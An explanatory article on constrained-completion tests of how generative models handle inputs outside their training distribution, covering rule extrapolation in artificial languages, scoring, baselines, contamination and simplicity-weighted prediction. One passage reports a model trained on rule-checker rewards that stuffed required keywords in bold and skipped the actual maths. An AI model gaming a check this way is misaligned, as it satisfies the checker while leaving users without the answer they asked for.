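# Testing generalisation beyond the training distribution with constrained-completion benchmarks

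## What a constrained-completion test is

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new ones. Suppose a developer trains an image generator on captioned pictures of red cars, blue cars and red buses, and then asks it for a blue bus. The training pictures include blue things and buses, but no blue buses. If the model produces a blue bus, it has gone beyond any single example it learned from, whereas a blue car or a red bus would only repeat a combination from the training pictures.

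In a constrained-completion test, the tester fixes part of an input so that it lies outside the model's training data, lets the model fill in the rest, and scores whether the result is valid. Researchers use such tests in work on formal languages, linguistics, image and video generation, and chatbot evaluation. They seldom cite work from the other fields and share no name for the method, so "constrained-completion test" is a description rather than an established term.

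The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different examples occur in a model's training data. In the blue-bus example, these are perhaps one third each for red cars, blue cars and red buses, and zero for blue buses. An input with zero or very low probability under this distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD), and any other input is in-distribution. The fixed part is the portion that the tester sets, here the request for a blue bus. In other tests it is the opening of a string or the first frames of a video. The completion is what the model produces to fill in the rest, here the picture. A valid completion is one that meets the test's stated standard, and there may be many. A double-decker from the side and a school bus from the front both pass, as long as they are blue. The constraint is the rule by which the tester chooses OOD fixed parts, here "pair a colour with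 a vehicle that it never accompanied in training".

In symbols, an example is a pair $(c, y)$ of fixed part and completion. The tester picks $c$ with $P_{\text{train}}(c)$ zero or very small, the model draws $y$ from its own distribution $q(y \mid c)$, and the score is the probability that $y$ lies in the set $V(c)$ of valid completions:

$$S(c) = \Pr_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\, y \in V(c) \,\right]$$

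The tester estimates it by drawing a batch of completions and counting. For example, if 40 of 100 pictures show a blue bus, the estimate is 0.4. The reported figure is usually an average over many fixed parts. *DCR* (2026), a study of rare combinations in image generation, uses a score of nearly the same form and estimates it on 400 prompts.

The training distribution cannot supply $V(c)$ when $c$ never occurs in it, because the probability of $y$ given $c$, $P_{\text{train}}(c, y) / P_{\text{train}}(c)$, is then zero divided by zero. The tester therefore has to decide which completions are valid. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* that a language model still assigns probabilities to completions of such a prompt. Those probabilities come from the model's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one extension of its training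 data over others that fit equally well.

### Two neighbouring kinds of test

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random share of the data before training and measure performance on it afterwards. These examples are new to the model, but they come from the same distribution as the training data. In the toy case, they would be new pictures of red cars, blue cars and red buses. A good result shows that the model has not merely memorised individual pictures, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle blue buses.

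An experiment by Mészáros and colleagues shows how little in-distribution performance can reveal about performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. They trained several kinds of network on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Four of the networks had almost the same error on held-out strings (a test loss between 0.019 and 0.022) and completed every in-distribution prompt correctly. On OOD prompts, the share of completions with equal numbers of a's and b's ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. The network with the best OOD score, a Transformer (the design behind most current language models), had the highest held-out error of the four.

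A classification test under distribution shift is more similar to a constrained-completion test. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) describes a general method, which uses side information attached to existing photographs to define some of them as unusual and tests only on those. One unusual picture for the label "airplane" shows the inside of a cabin, with no sky in view, and the model has to say whether an airplane is present. Only one label is correct, so $V(c)$ has exactly one member and a blind guess between the two labels has a fair chance of being right, but the image generator has to construct an entire bus. The unusual photographs also have a low but non-zero probability in training, whereas a completion tester can often make $P_{\text{train}}(c)$ zero.

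Madras and Zemel used two criteria for "unusual" images. One was the absence of objects that normally accompany the target, and the other was how far an image's captions lie from typical captions for that target. The two criteria selected different photographs and could lead to different conclusions about the same training methods. A completion score likewise depends on the constraint, and some constraints are far more informative than others.

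### Ways to put the fixed part out of distribution

The blue bus is a held-out combination, a pairing of familiar elements deliberately kept out of training. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) describes a recent version that uses drawings of circles varying in background (light or dark), colour (blue or red) and size (large or small). A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, was trained on four of the eight possible combinations, with 50,000 examples of each. These four were a base setting and the three settings that changed one of its attributes. The model also accurately drew the other four combinations, which changed two or three attributes at once. In an earlier paper, *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) asked whether a generator trained on red triangles, blue triangles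 and red circles would ever produce a blue circle.

A test can also use a value outside the trained range, whereas a held-out combination contains only elements that appeared in training. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, asks image models for more objects than any training picture contained. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained language models on instructions such as "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, and tested them with N between 1 and 20. Those models did consistently worse than models whose training range matched or contained the test range. However, the small values of N were new only relative to that last stage of training, since the underlying language model's earlier training almost certainly included requests for short answers.

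A tester can also use a prompt that breaks one rule and check whether the model still follows another. The strings of a's and b's above follow two rules: the counts are equal, and all a's come before all b's. The prompt "bbaab" violates the ordering, and no continuation can repair that, but adding one more "a" would make the counts equal, at three each.

Linguists often test a word in a context withheld from training. In Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020), a benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, the word "hedgehog" occurs in training only as part of a subject, as in "The hedgehog saw the cat". The test sentences use it as an object. One could also call this a held-out combination of word and grammatical role, since the two differ little. The practical difference is that the word itself is also rare, appearing in only one training example.

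The remaining device is an altered convention, in which a familiar symbol is given a new meaning. A prompt might state that "+" stands for multiplication and then ask for 3 + 4. The valid completion is 12, and the habitual one is 7. This works only on a model that has learned the usual meaning. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, replaced the symbols for logical and other operators with arbitrary letters and trained small models from scratch on the result. These models had no convention to overcome, because they had never been trained on the usual symbols. Accuracy stayed about the same on three of the four operator pairs examined and rose on the fourth, which Gray attributes to random variation between runs.

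### Ways to score the completion

When the standard is a formal rule, a few lines of code can apply it. A rule checker counts the a's and b's, or the sentences, and returns pass or fail. It takes little compute and is reproducible, but it measures nothing outside its rule. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model trained with rewards for passing such checks. The model was asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and to include certain keywords in its answer. It wrote the keywords repeatedly in bold type and did no mathematics. More generally, their training raised the checkers' scores, while a second language model, acting as judge, rated the answers worse than before.

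An empty answer can also pass. A linear model in Mészáros and colleagues' study ended every string immediately. An empty completion adds no "a" after a "b", so the model scored a perfect 1.0 on the ordering rule.

When a test concerns a world with known dynamics, the tester can check a model's completion against a simulator's output. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, do this with cellular automata, grids of black and white cells in which a fixed local rule sets each cell's next state. A model sees eight frames of an 8 × 8 grid governed by a rule absent from its training, and must produce the next eight. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, got 96.3% of the cells right but only 18.9% of the continuations entirely right. Per-cell accuracy can be high even when many continuations contain mistakes, because each continuation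 has 512 cells. Even at 99.9% accuracy per cell, with independent errors, $0.999^{512} \approx 0.60$, so about two continuations in five would contain a mistake. Scoring whole continuations has the opposite fault, since it treats one wrong cell and five hundred wrong cells alike.

A simulator also returns a single true future even when the fixed part doesn't determine it. Guo and Liu found that, without filtering, a third of their sequences required a rule entry that the eight observed frames never showed. They removed these sequences from the main tests and studied missing evidence separately, using a family of rules whose regularities make it possible to infer the missing entry.

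No short program can recognise a bus in an image, so testers often use a classifier or some other trained network to identify the attributes. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) uses a vision network to measure the distance from each generated image to real images of eight attribute combinations, and counts a success when the nearest real image has the requested combination. One generator succeeded on 27% of its samples for an unseen combination. However, the network used for checking has its own training distribution. Blue buses may lie outside that distribution too, in which case a recorded failure could come from either network. Automatic judges also become outdated. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *GenEval 2* that the judge in GenEval, a popular image benchmark, agreed well with people at its release but became less reliable for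 newer generators.

A tester can compare probabilities instead of reading the model's output. The tester writes one valid candidate $y^+$ and one invalid candidate $y^-$, and checks whether $q(y^+ \mid c)$ exceeds $q(y^- \mid c)$. For example, "are" should be more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, analysed 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Their results support the method within minimal pairs, whose members differ very little in meaning. Across unpaired sentences, probability did not separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones well, because it also depends on what a sentence says. A model can pass the comparison and still produce a third, invalid completion, since both candidates might have a probability below one in a million.

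Zhao and colleagues measured colour, size and position by algorithm but relied on three human evaluators to judge the shape and number of objects. People are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks now use a large model instead. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a Gemini model and human annotators ranked image generators almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96). But 53% of the 168 individual judgements on which they disagreed concerned how elements combine or relate to one another, which is what a blue-bus test measures. A model judge of this quality is probably good enough to rank generators, but its judgement of a single unusual picture deserves less trust.

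### Chance and copying baselines

Suppose the image generator returns 30 blue buses in 100 attempts. The chance baseline is the score of a model that fills in the rest at random. If it picks red or blue, and car or bus, with equal probability, it produces a blue bus in ½ × ½ = 25% of cases. The copying baseline is the score of a method that answers by similarity to stored training examples. For a blue bus, the two closest examples are a blue car and a red bus, which are equally similar and both wrong, so it scores 0%. The generator's 30% is well above the copying baseline but, with only 100 samples, hard to distinguish from chance.

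Both baselines depend on what counts as a valid completion. If any bus counts, the chance baseline rises to 50%, and so does the score of a copier that breaks ties with a coin toss. The chance baseline also depends on what is being chosen at random, since random pixels would almost never form a bus.

Raw scores are hard to compare without knowing how chance and a simple baseline would score. Mészáros and colleagues define chance as choosing every next symbol with equal probability. For their a-and-b strings, this gives equal counts on 15.4% of OOD prompts, against 65.7% for the best network. For a language with three letters, the best network scored only 18.7%, but chance was 0.3%, so the lower score is the larger multiple of chance. Their linear model always stopped immediately, yet it scored 27.5% on equal counts, presumably because some prompts were already balanced. Mamba, one of the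 serious networks, scored 29.6%, so comparing it with chance alone would overstate its ability.

It is therefore useful to run several trivial methods. *CellARC* (2025), a set of puzzles based on cellular automata, has four: repeat the input, fill the answer with the most common colour, choose colours at random, and look up local patterns in the worked examples.

Gray designed a test in which copying the answers to similar patterns must fail. In one of the automata, a cell's next state is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray withholds the answer for one pattern, say 111, for which the correct output is 1. The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, each contain two ones and give 0, so a method that copies from them outputs 0. Copying gives the wrong answer whichever pattern is missing, because changing any one bit reverses the output.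 Gray proves that nearest-neighbour methods and several more refined variants score 0% on this automaton. A method that gets the missing entry right must therefore use something other than similarity between the raw patterns. For a different automaton in the same study, always guessing the most common output scores 62.5%. A network trained to predict only a single step ahead scored 63.1%, only 0.6 percentage points higher, which is little evidence of even partial success.

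A baseline gives the score that copying would earn, but it doesn't show whether a particular model copied. To check that, one can search the model's outputs for stored material. *Infinite Worlds from One Example* (2026) does this for a generator that extends a pattern from a single example. On five patterns where valid outputs could differ from a tiling of the example, few of the generator's 16 × 16 patches occurred in the tiled example. None of its multicoloured rows was a row of the example, whereas every row from a copying program was.

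### Known and unknown training data

Everything so far assumes that the tester knows $P_{\text{train}}(c)$. People who train a small model from scratch on data they control know it at least approximately. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly OOD data are hard to define for language models with massive training sets, so it uses a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-written stories that should contain essentially no typos. A story with typos is then OOD for that model. Similarly, Gray uses small models because one can rarely rule out that a vast and opaque corpus contained something similar to the test item.

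Such experiments can show that it is possible for a given architecture, with given training, to produce valid completions for cases absent from its training data. Gray's result counts against the view that Transformers can only interpolate between stored examples. It does not establish when the same ability arises in large-scale language training, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

A deployed model is one in public use whose training data outsiders cannot fully inspect. Tests on deployed models give direct evidence about the systems people use, but testers have to guess at $P_{\text{train}}(c)$. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, found that most studies controlled the difference between the test set and the final training set. Far fewer looked at how the test set differed from the much larger body of text used for pretraining, the first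 and broadest stage of training.

That gap can spoil a careful design. In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) examined T5, a language model pretrained on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of web text, which must have included "hedgehog" as an object. T5 scored about 83% on the original COGS test. It scored between 64% and 69% when they replaced the controlled words with invented ones such as "bahufowu", which they had confirmed were absent from the pretraining text. They attribute the difference to earlier exposure. Some of it may come from the oddness of the new words, since T5 got only 70% to 78% right even when an invented word stayed in its familiar role. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found the same drop in pretrained models after replacing words, and none in models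 without pretraining. This fits the exposure account, but oddness could also explain it, since every word starts out equally unfamiliar to a model without pretraining.

Kim and colleagues could at least search T5's corpus, but even an open corpus is difficult to search for content. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found such duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming benchmarks, even though they searched only 1% of the pretraining data, along with all of the later training data. No standard filtering method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The content of a fixed part can therefore be in-distribution even when its exact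 wording is absent from the corpus.

For deployed models, a high score may therefore reflect either generalisation or earlier exposure to the right answers, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Such exposure is unlikely to explain a low score, but a misread prompt or a faulty checker could.

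## Prompts that break one rule of an artificial language

With an artificial language, the tester knows what the training data contained. A few explicit rules define the legal strings, a program generates the training set from them, and every string that breaks a rule has probability zero under the training distribution. Mészáros and colleagues use languages with two rules, and every training string obeys both. They break one rule in each test prompt and check whether the completed string obeys the other. They call success on this test "rule extrapolation".

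The test grew out of a smaller experiment by several of the same researchers. In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on $a^n b^n$, the language from the previous section in which a's are followed by equally many b's. On OOD prompts, the networks followed the counting rule much more often than chance, although no training string followed that rule without also following the ordering rule.

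The prompt "bbaab" needs one more "a", or a longer completion such as "aab", which brings both counts to four. The training strings are a poor guide here because an "a" never follows a "b" in them. A method that matched the end of the prompt, "aab", to the training string "aabb" would add a "b" and make the imbalance worse.

### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues repeat the test on six languages:

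| Language | Example | Rule that the score checks | Rule that the prompt breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. b, then any string with an even number of a's | baba | even number of a's | starts with b |
| 2. $b^n a^{2m}$ | bbaa | even number of a's | b's before a's |
| 3. $a^n b^n$ | aabb | equal counts | a's before b's |
| 4. Nested brackets | ([]()) | square brackets pair and nest | parentheses pair and nest |
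| 5. $a^n b^n c^n$ | aabbcc | equal counts | a's, then b's, then c's |
| 6. Brackets that may cross | ([)] | square brackets pair | parentheses pair |

Languages 1 and 2 are regular, so a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise them. It has to store little more than whether the number of a's so far is odd or even. Languages 3 and 4 are context-free and require something like a counter or a stack. Languages 5 and 6 belong to a still larger class, the context-sensitive languages. This ranking, the Chomsky hierarchy, comes from linguistics, and Mészáros and colleagues caution that it may not match what is difficult for a neural network.

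For languages 1 and 3, the prompts are every possible string of eight letters, and for language 5, every possible string of five letters. Prompts that can still be completed into a legal string are in-distribution, and the rest are OOD. For language 2, the researchers put an extra "a" in front of legal prompts. For the two bracket languages, they change "([" at the start of a prompt to ")[", an error that no later symbol can correct.

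The study compares five architectures. The linear model is the simplest. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, and the xLSTM is a 2024 extension with a larger, matrix-shaped memory. Mamba also compresses the past into a fixed-size state, but it selects what to store based on the input. The Transformer keeps all earlier symbols available and compares each new symbol with them.

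The networks and training sets are small. Each regular language has 15,000 training strings, while nested brackets have 512, $a^n b^n$ has 128 and $a^n b^n c^n$ has 85. The last two sets contain every legal string of up to 256 letters, so a network could complete the in-distribution prompts from memory. The networks complete prompts by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol at every step.

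The next table gives the share of completed OOD strings that obey the rule their prompts leave unbroken, averaged over five seeds (training runs with different random starting points). The in-distribution score on the same rule is in parentheses.

| Language | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. b + even a's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 (0.93) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.45 (0.39) |
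| 2. $b^n a^{2m}$ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.83) | 0.96 (0.90) | 0.07 (0.16) |
| 3. $a^n b^n$ | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 (1.00) | 0.44 (1.00) | 0.30 (1.00) | 0.66 (1.00) |
| 4. Nested brackets | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.54 (0.96) | 0.69 (0.71) | 0.64 (0.70) | 0.98 (0.97) |
| 5. $a^n b^n c^n$ | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.07 (1.00) | 0.12 (1.00) | 0.10 (1.00) | 0.19 (1.00) |
| 6. Crossing brackets | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1.00 (0.98) | 0.77 (0.79) | 0.68 (0.75) | 0.98 (1.00) |

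The LSTM does best on the regular languages, though it ties with the xLSTM on the second, and the Transformer does best or nearly best on the other four languages.

### Checking the scores

The Transformer fails on the regular languages even when the prompts are in-distribution, so its poor results on out-of-distribution prompts don't show a specific failure to extrapolate. A network that has not learned to produce an even number of a's cannot apply that rule to new prompts. Mészáros and colleagues connect the failure to earlier findings that Transformers struggle with parity (whether a count is odd or even). They also found that changing the number of layers and attention heads did not help much.

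Scores far below 50% are surprising for parity, because stopping at a random point gives an even count about half the time. The Transformer probably scores this low because many of its completions never end, and the evaluation accepts only completions with an end marker. Scores also vary widely between runs. On language 2, the Transformer's in-distribution score on the ordering rule has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.41, which is about what one good run and four complete failures would give.

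On $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^n c^n$, all four serious networks score perfectly in-distribution, so differences in their OOD scores reflect how well they extrapolate. With five runs each, the Transformer's lead over Mamba on $a^n b^n$ is clear, but its lead over the xLSTM could be due to chance because the xLSTM's runs have a standard deviation of 0.25.

Of the 256 eight-letter strings of a's and b's, five are legal $a^n b^n$ strings or the beginnings of them, which leaves 251 OOD prompts. In 69 of these the counts are already equal, so a model that always stops immediately scores 69/251 = 27.5%, which is exactly the linear model's result. Another 89 prompts have too few b's. The remaining 93 have too few a's, and only these require a network to write an "a" after a "b".

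Once a "b" has appeared, a program could add b's until the counts match, stopping if there is nothing to add. It would get 158 of the 251 prompts (62.9%) right, and its own additions would never break the ordering rule. The Transformer averaged 65.7% on equal counts and 100% on ordering within the completion. If unfinished completions count as failures, at least one of its runs must have supplied some missing a's, because the average is above 62.9%. Apart from that, these figures are compatible with networks that learned something close to this program. The published tables do not split the score by which letter was missing, so they cannot show whether the networks did. Even this program has to count letters correctly in scrambled strings unlike any in training, so a score near 63% would still reflect some extrapolation.

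The prompts for $a^n b^n c^n$ have a cleaner design. Each has five letters, so it can't contain equal numbers of a, b and c, and a model that stops immediately always fails. None of the Transformer's 19% therefore comes from prompts that were already balanced.

In the bracket languages, a network could also pair the square brackets correctly without taking account of the broken rule. Given the prompt ")[()", which leaves one square bracket open, a network that treated the first symbol as the usual "(" would write "])". This is unlikely for the Transformer, because Mészáros and colleagues also check the parentheses in everything after the initial ")", where the extra ")" would count as an error, and the Transformer scores 1.00 on that check for nested brackets. Outside the counting languages, the clearest failure to extrapolate is the LSTM's drop from 0.96 to 0.54 on nested brackets.

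The researchers report the highest accuracy each network reached on each rule during training, on the grounds that accuracy can change a lot while the test loss barely moves. This choice favours high scores, and a network may reach its best accuracy on the two rules at different times. The ranking also depends on how the networks generate text. The Transformer leads on the non-regular languages with greedy decoding, but the LSTM appeared to do best when the researchers sampled each symbol from the network's probabilities.

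A pilot study with 14 people gives a rough human comparison. Participants saw three legal strings from each of language 1 and language 3 ($a^n b^n$) and then completed OOD prompts. Their answers obeyed the surviving rule 65% of the time on language 1 and 42% on $a^n b^n$. On $a^n b^n$ they more often kept their own additions in order (62%) than balanced the counts. The sample is far too small for conclusions about people, and three examples are hardly comparable with thousands of passes through a training set. But the answers suggest that balancing the counts, which the test treats as the valid response, is not the only continuation people find natural.

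### Why the training data leave the continuation open

A language model consists of conditional probabilities, one distribution over the next symbol for every possible prefix. Multiplying them along a string gives the probability of the whole string, the joint distribution:

$$q(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} q(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

Training data come from a joint distribution, so at best they determine the left-hand side. For a string that starts with "bbaab", the first factor on the right, the probability of starting with "b", is zero. The product is therefore zero, and the later factors can take any value without changing the joint distribution.

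For example, suppose that model A completes "bbaab" with an "a" and model B stops at once. Both give every legal string its correct probability and every illegal string zero, so they have the same loss on any amount of training or held-out data from the same distribution, even an infinite amount. Yet only model A extrapolates the counting rule.

Reizinger and colleagues produced such cases with real networks, some trained to follow the counting rule on OOD prompts and others trained against it. The test losses were the same, but the extrapolation scores were very different. (A related gap, between finitely many examples and the rule they are meant to teach, is the basis of a philosophical objection to OOD tests in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026).)

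### A predictor weighted by simplicity

If the data do not determine the continuation, one can ask what an ideal reasoner should predict. Mészáros and colleagues adapt an idea that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, which is to consider every computable explanation of the data and trust the simpler ones more. Their predictor is a weighted average over programs:

$$p_R(x_n \mid x_{<n}, D) = \sum_i w_i(D)\, p_i(x_n \mid x_{<n}), \qquad w_i(D) = \frac{2^{-K(p_i)}\, p_i(D)}{\sum_j 2^{-K(p_j)}\, p_j(D)}$$

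Here $x_{<n}$ is the prompt, $x_n$ the next symbol and $D$ the set of training strings. Each $p_i$ is a program that gives probabilities for the next symbol after every possible prompt, including prompts it would never generate itself. $p_i(D)$ is the probability that it assigns to the training strings. $K(p_i)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest code that computes it on some fixed universal computer. The factor $2^{-K(p_i)}$ halves a program's starting weight for every additional bit. Finally, $w_i(D)$ is the weight after training. (The paper divides by the true probability of the data instead of the sum over $j$, which rescales all the weights equally.)

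Models A and B fit the training strings equally well, so $p_A(D) = p_B(D)$ and the ratio of A's weight to B's is $2^{K(p_B) - K(p_A)}$. If B takes ten more bits to write down than A, it gets about a thousandth of A's weight, and more training data will never change that. By contrast, ordinary Solomonoff prediction converges to the truth for any positive starting weights. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the usual guarantee that the mixture gives every string $x$ a probability of at least $w_\mu \mu(x)$, where $\mu$ is the true source and $w_\mu$ is its weight. For an OOD prompt $\mu(x)$ is zero, so this lower bound is also zero and doesn't constrain the mixture's prediction.

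The weights depend on the training strings, not on the test prompt. If the prompt counted as evidence, it would eliminate every program that assigns it probability zero, including all those that have learned the language perfectly. Mészáros and colleagues justify excluding the prompt by treating it as an intervention. Someone other than the language model has altered it, so it is not evidence about how the model works.

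It is less clear that this predictor would extrapolate the counting rule. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and the paper gives no estimates of it for competing programs. Its argument here is informal, and it conjectures that approximations of the predictor would extrapolate rules better. "Add whichever letter is missing" is a short program, but so is "add missing b's, otherwise stop", and both fit $a^n b^n$ perfectly. A preference for simplicity favours the first only if it is shorter, which may depend on the choice of universal computer.

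Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, address the same gap by using similarity between prompts. Their model alters the prompt at random, for instance by inserting synonyms, and then predicts from the altered version. Its predictions for an unfamiliar prompt therefore draw on those for similar prompts. In a simulation where each word depends only on the one before, this reduced the error for words absent from training. However, the simulation draws the true probabilities of what follows each word independently, so the training data contain no information about what follows an unseen word. The improvement must therefore come from more cautious guesses, not a learned rule. The method also seems poorly suited to exact rules, since inserting a single letter into "bbaab" changes the count.

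### Which rule a network learns first

To look for a preference for simplicity during training, Mészáros and colleagues periodically computed the probability that a Transformer trained on $a^n b^n$ assigned to each string of eight letters. Nine of the 256 strings obey the ordering rule, 70 have equal counts, and only "aaaabbbb" meets both conditions. The probability was spread roughly evenly at first, then moved to the nine ordered strings, and later concentrated on "aaaabbbb".

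The network thus learned the ordering rule first, then learned the whole language as a subset of the ordered strings. Mészáros and colleagues argue that ordered strings are simpler to generate than balanced ones, so a learner that prefers simple programs would learn the ordering rule first. An LSTM went through the same two stages, with a shorter gap between them. Mamba favoured ordered strings even before training, so its curve is weaker evidence about learning.

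The plots show only one run per architecture. A learner that picks up short-range patterns first would also produce the same curves, without any general preference for short programs, because the ordering rule can be checked from neighbouring letters (a "b" is never followed by an "a"), while the counting rule depends on the whole string.

### Whether language models approximate this predictor

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary training approximates the Solomonoff prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. A language model can compress a string $x$ into roughly $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, where $P(x)$ is the probability it gives the string. The model and the compressed code together form a program that outputs $x$. Lower loss makes the code shorter, so programs of this kind contribute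 more to Solomonoff's sum over all programs that produce $x$.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept the construction but dispute the conclusion. The programs built from a language model are only some of those in the sum, and their growing contribution does not show that the rest is negligible. The training loss rewards matching the training distribution and has no term that weights programs by length, although a network might still learn to behave as if the loss had one.

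The objection is particularly strong for OOD prompts. A well-trained $a^n b^n$ model gives "bbaab" almost no probability, so its compressed code for that string is very long, while a short program can print the five letters. The programs built from the model therefore account for a tiny part of the sum, and Wan and Mei's approximation is least justified for the prompts that a rule-extrapolation test uses.

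Zenil and colleagues also measured 26 publicly available language models on sequences of three digits. They used a class of 177,591 simple generators, for which they could compute a simplicity-weighted mixture directly. If a mixture gives a weight of one tenth to a predictor that uses only the frequencies of the digits so far, it can never fall more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits behind that predictor in total loss. On their worst sequences of 24 digits, all 26 models fell further behind than that, the best by 4.5 bits and the median by 36.5. On sequences of 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as a mixture with a smaller weight on the frequency predictor would. The measurements therefore rule out one particular mixture for all the models, but not simplicity weighting in general.

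### Whether better prediction brings better extrapolation

A network has to predict reasonably well before it can extrapolate. The linear model never reached a low loss and did no better than ending the string immediately. Among networks that do predict well, test loss is as poor a predictor of extrapolation on language 1 as on $a^n b^n$. The LSTM, Mamba and the Transformer had test losses of 0.276, 0.274 and 0.277, but their OOD scores were 0.86, 0.59 and 0.45. Most letters in language 1 are free, and the parity rule only restricts where a string may end, so missing the rule entirely adds little to a network's loss.

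The same holds among networks of one architecture. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined many Transformers that classify strings of brackets, all with high in-distribution accuracy. On OOD strings, their accuracies fell into two clusters, one near 0% and one high. The paper takes this as evidence that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. If rule extrapolation results cluster in the same way, an average over five seeds may mostly reflect how many runs landed in the high-accuracy cluster.

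Zenil and colleagues tested the link between prediction and extrapolation with binary sequences from 48 simple generators. Each predictor was given 16 bits and had to continue the sequence for another 64. A statistical method that predicts from up to eight preceding bits had a far lower log loss than a small Transformer trained on the same 16 bits (0.81 against 6.89), but both had accuracies close to chance (53.8% and 54.4%, respectively). The gap in loss therefore mostly reflects the Transformer's much greater confidence in its mistakes, and the comparison provides little evidence about capable models.

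Predictors that averaged over the generators compatible with the 16 bits reached 65.4% accuracy when the weights fell exponentially with program length, and 74.8% when the weights were equal. Both had the advantage of a list of candidates that included the true generator. Given such a list, a strong preference for short programs reduced accuracy. This counts against the $2^{-K}$ rule as a practical method, though it does not refute it as an ideal.

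*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that next-token training can hurt generalisation. Its task requires a model to combine two facts that share an entity. In every seed, models trained to predict every token ended with lower out-of-distribution accuracy than models trained only on the answers. The paper compares the frequencies in the training set with a reference distribution that treats all entities alike. A model reaches the lowest possible next-token loss by reproducing the training frequencies, including chance pairings of entities and facts.

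## Withheld rule entries and unfamiliar routes

The training strings in the previous section do not determine how "bbaab" continues, so a network that continues it wrongly has not overlooked any evidence. Gray instead withholds something that the training data still determine indirectly. A small Transformer learns to predict a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones updated by a fixed rule. During training, the network never gets feedback on its predictions for one entry of that rule. A simulator produces both the training rows and the correct answers.

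### An entry whose neighbours mislead

Rule 150 is the odd-number-of-ones automaton from the first section, which computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of a cell and its two neighbours. It has eight entries, one for each three-bit pattern, and 111 is again the withheld one:

| Pattern | Bits that differ from 111 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |
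| 111 | – | withheld (correct answer: 1) |

The three nearest patterns all give the wrong answer, but the more distant ones might correct them. To check, let each known pattern vote for its own output, with a weight $w(d)$ that depends on the number $d$ of differing bits. Counting votes for 1 as positive and votes for 0 as negative, the total is

$$S = -3w(1) + 3w(2) - w(3)$$

A similarity method gives closer patterns at least as much weight as distant ones, so $w(1) \geq w(2)$ and the total cannot be positive. Even an equal vote among all seven patterns gives 0, by four to three. More refined methods, including kernel methods and decision trees, also score 0%.

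Longer sequences did not help these methods much. A random forest (a large set of decision trees) with the same inputs and feedback as the Transformer predicted the other cells perfectly but got at most 0.4% of the withheld cells right. A nearest-neighbour method that compared whole rows of 101 cells got about 42% right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because two rows can match well overall and still differ in the three cells that matter.

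### How later rows determine the entry

The missing output affects what happens next. Take a ring of seven cells, so that the last cell is next to the first:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cell 3 starts in the middle of a 111, so training gives no feedback on its value at step 1. No other cell at step 1 depends on that value, so the first step alone leaves it undetermined. At step 2, cell 2 depends on the pattern "1 0 ?", where the unknown is cell 3's value. Cell 2 would become 1 if the pattern were 100 and 0 if it were 101. It becomes 0, so the missing output must be 1.

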